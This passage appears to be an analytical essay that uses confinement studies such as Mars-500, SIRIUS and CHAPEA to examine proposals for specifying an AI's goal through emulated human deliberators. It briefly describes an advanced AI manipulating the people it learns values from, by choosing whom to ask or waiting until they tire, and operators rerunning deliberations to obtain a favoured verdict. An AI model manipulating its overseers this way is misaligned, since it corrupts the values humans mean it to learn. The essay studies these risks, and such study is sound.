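In SFINCSS-99, a simulation at the Moscow institute, one participant left on day 63 after a New Year's party. The participant was in one of the two 110-day groups, which had one Russian, one Austrian, one Japanese and one Canadian member. The four Russians in the 240-day group, who shared the facility with the newcomers, all stayed, one of them for 263 days. One departure among 12 people is compatible with a true rate of between under 1% and 38%. The departure also shows why crewmates are not independent, since a quarrel that leads one person to leave must involve someone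 else.

In SIRIUS-21, an eight-month simulated Moon mission in the same facility, one woman withdrew because of an injury. ESA's *Big scientific brother* (2021) already described a crew of five in December 2021, a month after the start. It gives the planned length as 240 days, whereas *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* reports 254 days of isolation. SIRIUS-23 lasted a year, to 14 November 2024, with four women and two men. TASS's *Year-long SIRIUS-23 isolation experiment simulating flight to Moon kicks off in Moscow* lists the same six people at the start as Interfax's *Russian-Belarusian crew spends year in isolation to simulate long-term mission to Moon* does at the end, so nobody appears to have dropped out.

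NASA's CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog) missions each put four people in a 158-square-metre habitat in Houston. The first crew came out in July 2024. The second came out on 31 October 2026, according to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, after living with communication delays of up to 22 minutes each way. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports that this crew also spent two weeks with no outside contact, twice as long as the planned blackout in Mars-500.

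Together with Mars-500, that makes 20 people who began stays of a year or more, and all of them finished. If their outcomes were independent, the true withdrawal rate could still be as high as 17%. If we count crews instead, none of the four lost a member, but the true share of such crews that lose someone could be as high as 60%. The record is encouraging for anyone who needs volunteers to stay a year. It doesn't show how they felt or how well they thought, and the two known departures, over a quarrel and an injury, show little about lasting differences in temperament.

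### Behavioural results up to late 2026

No behavioural paper on either CHAPEA crew appears to have come out by early November 2026, when the second crew had two weeks of evaluations left. Ellis told NASA that "most days, I don't feel isolated", but people can manage how they come across in remarks for an agency's website at least as easily as in a questionnaire.

Glos, Salanitro and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep structure and autonomic nervous system state during four months of isolation*, used electrodes to record the sleep of the three men and three women in the SIRIUS-19 crew. The crew averaged 421, 431 and 360 minutes of sleep on the three undisturbed nights in isolation, so their sleep did not lengthen as it did in Mars-500. Their days were also much brighter than those in Mars-500, with at least 400 lux from 7:00 to 23:00, but three nights are too few to show that the light caused the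 difference.

On the last of those nights, day 117, the crew took an average of 52 minutes to fall asleep, with a standard deviation of 51. Some of them must have fallen asleep quickly while others lay awake for a long time. This large difference was stable only if the same men lay awake each time, which averages can't show.

The same experiment shows how little six people can prove. On day 54 the crew stayed up all night to unload a simulated cargo ship. In the morning they rated themselves 2.5 points sleepier on a nine-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and only four of the six showed it. A sample this small could also miss many subtler effects. In their report on four people, Yuan and colleagues used no significance tests and described each volunteer individually.

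*Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* reports that groups as a whole showed no change in cognitive performance across several long simulations and Antarctic stays. Some individuals seemed more vulnerable to losses of attention, memory or spatial ability, including people with depressive symptoms and people under heavy stress who slept badly. This fits Mars-500, where the crew's average was good even though one man had serious lapses. These results support the claim that people differ in how confinement affects them, but they don't show whether the same person would be vulnerable again in another crew.

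Researchers have begun to pool crews to get larger samples. *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog* explains that NASA repeats the same protocol over four missions in its HERA habitat to get enough subjects. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress in spaceflight analog environments* combines 52 people from HERA with 12 from SIRIUS. If a third of 64 independent people coped well, the interval would shrink from 4–78% to about 22–46%. These 64 people came from 15 crews, so they aren't fully independent and the interval would shrink less, but researchers could compare one crew with another.

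But the 52 people in HERA stayed only 45 days. Like a short trial period, such a stay would probably reveal problems like *b*'s and *f*'s but miss a late decline like *e*'s. To learn how common late declines are, researchers need to study many people over long stays. NASA says it plans a third year-long CHAPEA mission, nearly identical to the first two, which would bring the CHAPEA total to 12 people.

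## What the differences imply for choosing emulated people as deliberators

A space agency chooses people for a mission of known length and can bring them home afterwards. Someone choosing minds to emulate might run them for centuries of subjective time and then act on what they conclude. If people's responses to confinement vary as much as the Mars-500 crew's did, the choice of person could matter far more for emulation than for spaceflight. But emulation would make it possible to copy one person many times or put him through the same 520 days twice.

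### The proposal

The proposal begins with the difficulty of telling a powerful AI what to aim for. Nobody can write down human values completely, and an AI that pursued an incomplete list could do great harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers a way round this, which is to specify a process for working out what is valuable and have the AI follow the result. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a simple version:

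*U*(*w*) = the value a person would assign to world *w* after ideal reflection

The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected *U*. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the process exact. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises it, one models a single human brain mathematically, specifies an environment in which that brain reflects for centuries on what is good, and takes *U* to be whatever it settles on. This can define *U* precisely even if nobody can carry out the computation, just as there is a definite number of primes below some enormous limit even if nobody has counted them. The AI would estimate the result. Christiano offers this as, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem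 of controlling AI.

In this version the AI only has to predict the deliberator's conclusions, so the deliberator might never exist. People could also actually run the emulations. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how emulation could preserve entire human minds so that later generations could ask them about future choices. Either way, it matters who is chosen and how his surroundings affect him. An AI that correctly predicts the conclusions of a mind that has gone wrong will still get a bad answer.

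The closed environment is meant to keep others from steering the result. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an advanced AI that learned values by questioning people could manipulate their answers, for example by choosing whom to ask which questions or by waiting until they were tired. Deliberators in a closed environment would be harder to manipulate this way, but they would have to live in isolation.

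Mars-500 is relevant to an objection the speaker raises in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, which is that simulating a whole person reproduces his biases along with his reasoning. The emulations might become wiser, but they might also stay stuck in their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in unprecedented circumstances, or gradually develop different values. The speaker also doubts that anyone could pick the right person, since even history's most virtuous people look morally flawed in hindsight.

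None of these authors appears to draw on Mars-500, so its relevance to their proposals is an inference. It is a fairly long inference because the six men were running a mock spaceship, not trying to settle questions of value.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for the technology, two years before the 520-day run began. It followed a workshop in Oxford that, according to *Brain emulation roadmap*, avoided the philosophical issues and the social and economic consequences of emulation. The experts there discussed how to emulate a brain rather than whose brain to emulate.

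*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reassessed the field seventeen years later. An emulation requires recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a computer model that reproduces how the brain works. Ordinary brain scans can't resolve single neurons, so researchers must use invasive methods. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

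According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism at the time was of a roundworm. The simulated worm moved in a basic way but couldn't learn, and it didn't reproduce any particular worm. Researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly in 2024, but by 2026 nobody had emulated a whole fly or completed the wiring diagram of a mouse.

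In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million. Having people check the resulting map would cost another $7–21 billion, though AI is making that step cheaper. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, over 1,200 times as many. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation will happen eventually, but is likely a few decades away.

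According to the 2026 memo, scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. Unless people volunteer to die for the purpose, the candidates would therefore be people who had already died, most of them presumably old or ill, unlike the Mars-500 crew.

A deliberator also has to be able to learn and change its mind. Most existing simulations keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they might produce plausible behaviour for seconds or minutes but can't form new memories. Researchers know much less about how connections change over hours and days, a process that hormones, sleep, stress and genes all influence. The memo's author expects that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble a person after long-term drug use, recognisably himself but with a different personality and different control of his emotions. If someone were chosen for his even temper,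 his emulation might therefore lack it.

### Which findings could carry over

Crewmember *b*'s 25-hour day would be the easiest problem to prevent. It probably came from light that reached his eyes at the wrong hours, and an emulation's designers could supply bright mornings and dark nights that kept its clock at exactly 24 hours. But a faithful emulation would include the body clock, so designers who left out the light signal could cause the same problem in every emulated person. The crew's loss of leg power is even less relevant, unless the designers also simulate muscles.

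Lost sleep is a harder case, because an accurate copy of a brain that needs sleep will probably need it too. As a partial remedy, Shulman (2010) suggests in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that operators could save an emulation at its most alert and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, so that tiredness and boredom never build up. For tasks that take under an hour, Shulman thinks this might increase productivity severalfold.

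The remedy is less useful for long deliberation, because each fresh copy lacks everything its predecessor worked out. For longer tasks, Shulman would save new states after the emulation had learned what it needed. But if that learning took eight months of confinement, the new state would also contain any effect those months had on the emulation's mood.

Boredom and low mood depend on the brain, so a faithful emulation should be capable of both. The Mars-500 crew's late burst of energy is discouraging, because an emulated person facing centuries of reflection would have no release date to look forward to. If the operators planned to delete him when he finished, the approaching end might sap his energy instead.

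Relations with the people outside could suffer more than they did in Moscow, because emulations could run much faster than their overseers. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would wait almost 17 hours of its own time if an overseer took one minute to answer. If the overseer took a day, the emulation would wait 1,000 days, nearly twice the length of Mars-500. To keep the wait within even the longest delay in Mars-500, the overseer would have to answer within a second and a half.

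The operators could slow the emulations down for conversations. But the overseers would need to know when one was needed, and the Moscow simulations suggest that crews who manage alone tell the people outside less. Managing alone need not make the emulations unhappy, since the 105-day crew's mood improved with more autonomy.

The crew's shift from benevolence towards self-direction bears most directly on the proposal, because the deliberators would have to judge values. Even if such a shift would fade after release, an emulated deliberator would give its verdict while still confined. A shift caused by weariness with companions would distort the verdict, but one might want the shift to count if living apart had taught the deliberator something about what it cared for. The Mars-500 data can't distinguish these possibilities, and the crew took no tests of moral judgement that might have helped.

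### Copying one person

Selection is in one respect more promising for emulations than for astronauts. Crewmember *d* shows that some people can bear confinement. A space agency needs six such people for every crew, whereas an emulation project could find one and copy him.

Mars-500 leaves it very uncertain how many screened people would cope well. If one in three would, as two of the six men did, testing eight candidates would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 78%. For a 95% chance of finding one, it would take 74 candidates if the rate were 4%, and two if it were 78%.

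Shulman describes how one thorough examination of an emulation could cover every copy of it. The operators would test a saved emulation with psychological examinations and staged situations, and inspect its software directly. Every copy made from that saved state would start with the same motives. The copies' values might change as their experiences diverged, so they could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with new copies from the saved state.

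If the test is unreliable, however, copying can make every member of the panel fail together. Suppose that a person either copes or doesn't, and that all his copies share his fate. With one person in three coping, a panel of six copies of one screened person would fail entirely with probability 2/3, or 67%. Six different people, each failing independently, would all fail with probability

(2/3)^6 = 0.09

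The table also gives the chance that at least four of the six cope, which would matter if the panel decided by majority.

| Share of people who cope | All fail: six copies | All fail: six people | Four or more cope: six copies | Four or more cope: six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 78% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| One in three | 67% | 9% | 33% | 10% |
| 78% | 22% | 0.01% | 78% | 88% |

Six different people are always the safer choice if one sound member is enough, for example because he could convince the others or alert the overseers. If the panel needs a sound majority, different people are the better choice only when more than about 65% of people cope. In the middle case, six copies of one person are over three times as likely as six different people to provide that majority. Both kinds of panel would contain two people who cope on average, but copying concentrates the successes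 in some panels and the failures in others.

Both assumptions behind the table could be wrong. Copies of one man might not all succeed or fail together, since he could do well with one set of companions and badly with another. Mars-500 can't show how similar two runs of the same man would be, because each man went through it only once. Six different people might also fail together if their environment is badly designed, which would bring their results closer to those of the copies.

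### Using different people

The calculation leaves out another advantage of a diverse panel. Two people who both sleep well and keep their tempers for centuries may still disagree about what matters, because they went in with different values. A panel of copies of one person would give all the weight to his outlook, however well he coped.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar objection to appointing a "philosopher-sovereign", and its author expects that choosing whose brain to emulate would be extremely controversial. The author prefers an approach closer to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The version considered in the post involves simulating many people, possibly everyone, and looking for some form of consensus.

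But a larger group can go wrong in ways a single thinker can't. Its members might settle into factions, or give in to social pressure and mistake the result for agreement. Keeping them apart until each had reached a conclusion would reduce the pressure but would also deprive them of company and the chance to hear good objections. Mars-500 offers little guidance, because nobody spent the 520 days alone for comparison.

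### Repairing the environment

Selection would matter less if the designers could build surroundings in which almost anyone copes, and they would have far more control over the surroundings than the organisers in Moscow had. Simulated sunlight, a large garden and real privacy would need few resources compared with the emulation itself, and the designers could vary the company and the work when someone got bored. If the Mars-500 crew slowed down mainly because they had too little reason to move, giving people a purpose could help all of them, whereas selection helps only by leaving people out.

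The differences between the men limit this hope somewhat. Crewmembers *d* and *f* lived in the same rooms on the same timetable, and *d* slept well while *f* lay awake. But this shows only that the environment suited *d* better. In a simulation, each man could have surroundings that suited him, which was impossible in a shared habitat.

The choice of which discomforts to remove can affect how well an emulated person judges, though. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But the capacity to suffer also seems to be part of what makes people care about others' suffering, so someone who never felt hunger might judge worse in a different way. The author suggests that the simulation might include hunger but let the person make no decisions while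 hungry.

Boredom raises the same difficulty. It probably made the Mars-500 crew less active, but it also helps people abandon unproductive lines of argument. A deliberator who could pursue the same idea for a century without getting bored would be easy to keep in good spirits, but might find it hard to give up a mistaken idea.

### Deliberating without long confinement

The deliberators might not need to spend centuries inside. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a method that uses only sessions of a few days. A person receives a question and can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He can also put any related question to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once. The oracle gives the answer he would have reached if he had spent those few days on that question instead, again with the oracle's help.

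Suppose someone wants to know whether White can win a game of chess. He asks the oracle about the position after each possible first move. Each of those answers depends on what he would have said about the positions one move later, and so on until the positions are checkmates he can recognise himself. No single session involves much thinking, but together the sessions could cover the whole game.

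Let *J* be the oracle's answers, and *R* the answers the person gives after a few days with access to *J*. The answers count as his considered judgment when *J* = *R*, that is, when more reflection of the same kind would not change them. In practice, a very accurate prediction program would replace the oracle. It would supply 99% of the answers, and the person would work through the other 1% so that the program could learn from him.

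If this worked, most of what Mars-500 showed would no longer matter. Each session could begin with the same rested person, and nobody would be inside long enough to develop *e*'s late decline. The person's endurance would hardly matter, but his judgement and values would matter as much as before.

The method has its own weaknesses. A four-year-old with such an oracle would still give poor answers about political economy, and adults may likewise be unable to answer the hardest questions well in a few days. A persuasive mistake could also spread from one session to the next. In the article's extreme case, an answer causes whoever reads it to give the same answer to every other question. And some changes of mind about values may require living with an idea for years, which is impossible when sessions start afresh every few days.

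Living people could instead deliberate in the ordinary world, without emulation or confinement. An AI would protect them, let them argue for as long as they liked, and act on their decision. But the AI would share their world, so it would have many opportunities to influence them, and preventing that influence was the main reason for isolating the deliberators. Choosing between these arrangements requires judging whether confinement or outside influence is more likely to corrupt the decision, and Mars-500 provides evidence only about confinement.

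### Testing emulations at high speed

At 1,000 times human speed, a 520-day trial would take about 12½ hours (520 × 24 ÷ 1,000). The operators could put every candidate through it before choosing any. They could also repeat it from the same saved state, which would remedy one of the main weaknesses of Mars-500. If copies of *f* slept badly with every set of companions and under every kind of lighting, the cause would almost certainly lie in him, whereas it would lie in his circumstances if they slept badly only in the original crew.

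That speed would require a great deal of hardware. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mainly because of the memory required. At 1,000 times human speed, computation would become the bottleneck. By the memo's figures for computation, one person would then need roughly 5 to 15 million H100s, out of an expected world stock equivalent to 40 million at the end of 2026. The estimate is rough, and according to the memo, the appendices containing the full calculation are mostly the work of an AI model. A machine spread over several data centres might also be unable to keep up, because a thousandth of a second in the brain would take a millionth of a second outside, during which light travels only 300 metres.

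The cost of scanning would also limit how many people the operators could test. Scanning one human brain would cost around $1 billion, according to the memo, though some of the equipment could be reused for the next. Emulating 74 candidates to find one who copes could therefore cost tens of billions of dollars. Testing living people first and scanning only the promising ones would be far cheaper, so ordinary confinement studies like Mars-500 would still be useful even if high-speed trials were possible.

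A trial of 520 days would cover less than half a per cent of a deliberation lasting 300 years. Crewmember *e*'s mood worsened after more than eight months, and some people might stay well for a decade before they declined. At 1,000 times human speed, a trial of the full 300 years would take about 110 days. But by then the person would have finished deliberating, and the operators would be judging a verdict rather than choosing a deliberator.

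If emulations can suffer, the trials could also do serious harm. Confining 74 candidates for 520 days each would add up to about 105 years. Some of that time would resemble *f*'s insomnia or *e*'s low mood, and running the emulations quickly would not make it any shorter for them. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that simulated testing might be more ethical than ordinary testing if it reduced participants' suffering or made their consent possible. The Mars-500 crew could leave at any time, and an emulation could have a similar right to stop its own run. However, the results might miss the problems of those who stopped early unless the operators counted every departure.

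It is also unclear what the operators would owe the candidates they rejected. Shulman discusses the view that deleting an emulation and restarting it from the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening. He also cites a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third thought he survives, and slightly fewer thought he dies. Rejecting a candidate is not quite the same, since the candidate might have no successor. Saving the rejected candidates without running them would at least make it possible to restart them later.

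### Selecting for calm or compliance

Even a cheap and harmless trial could select the wrong people if it used the obvious rule of keeping the candidates who report no distress. In Mars-500, this rule would have favoured *a* and *b*, even though *b* was living on a 25-hour day, and excluded *e*, who may have been more candid as well as unhappier.

Suppose again that one candidate in three copes, and that half of those who don't cope conceal it. Of every six candidates, two cope and report no distress, two struggle and report it, and two struggle but report nothing. Choosing only people who report no distress raises the share who cope from a third to a half, but everyone in the other half hides his problems. The group would have fewer failures than one chosen without this filter, but the overseers would be much less likely to notice them.

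Measures that don't depend on self-report would help, as *f*'s reaction times did. With an emulation, the operators could in principle also observe the activity of every simulated neuron. They would still have to know what distress looks like at that level, and they would learn this mainly by comparing neural activity with people's self-reports.

Choosing people who never quarrel with their overseers could do more damage. In Mars-500, it would have excluded *e* and *f*, who made 85% of the conflict reports. An agency might reasonably accept that for a smoother mission, but deliberators have to be able to reach conclusions that nobody outside expected or wanted. If the overseers have set the question badly or overlooked an argument, the person who objects may be the most useful member of the panel. The Mars-500 forms don't show whether any of the complaints from *e* and *f* identified mistakes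 like these.

Shulman's methods for producing loyal copies would make this easier to get wrong, because the operators could test for agreement very thoroughly. His paper is about the competitive advantages of groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and such groups need uniform motives. A panel made by the same methods could be very stable and agree on everything, but its agreement would be poor evidence that it was right.

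Selecting for compliance might also wrong the emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity while also treating them well. It would be disturbing, for example, if an emulated person had agreed to everything because the operators deleted every version that objected.

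Whoever sets the criteria could decide the verdict in advance, even without meaning to. Shulman recommends shaping early emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", but the selectors would need a view of what benevolence is, which is part of what the deliberators are supposed to work out. A test of endurance could bias the panel too. People who are happy with little company may bear confinement best, and a panel of them might underrate how much friendship and family matter to everyone else.

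Deliberate manipulation would be easier still. Armstrong's manipulative AI could choose whom to question and when, but someone in control of emulations could also run the whole deliberation repeatedly and keep the run he liked. If 5% of runs reached the conclusion he wanted, 100 runs would give him a 99.4% chance of getting it at least once. He could then present that run as the considered judgement of a carefully screened person. To prevent this, the project would have to publish its criteria and the number of runs before anyone saw a conclusion, and afterwards report every run, including those it had stopped early.
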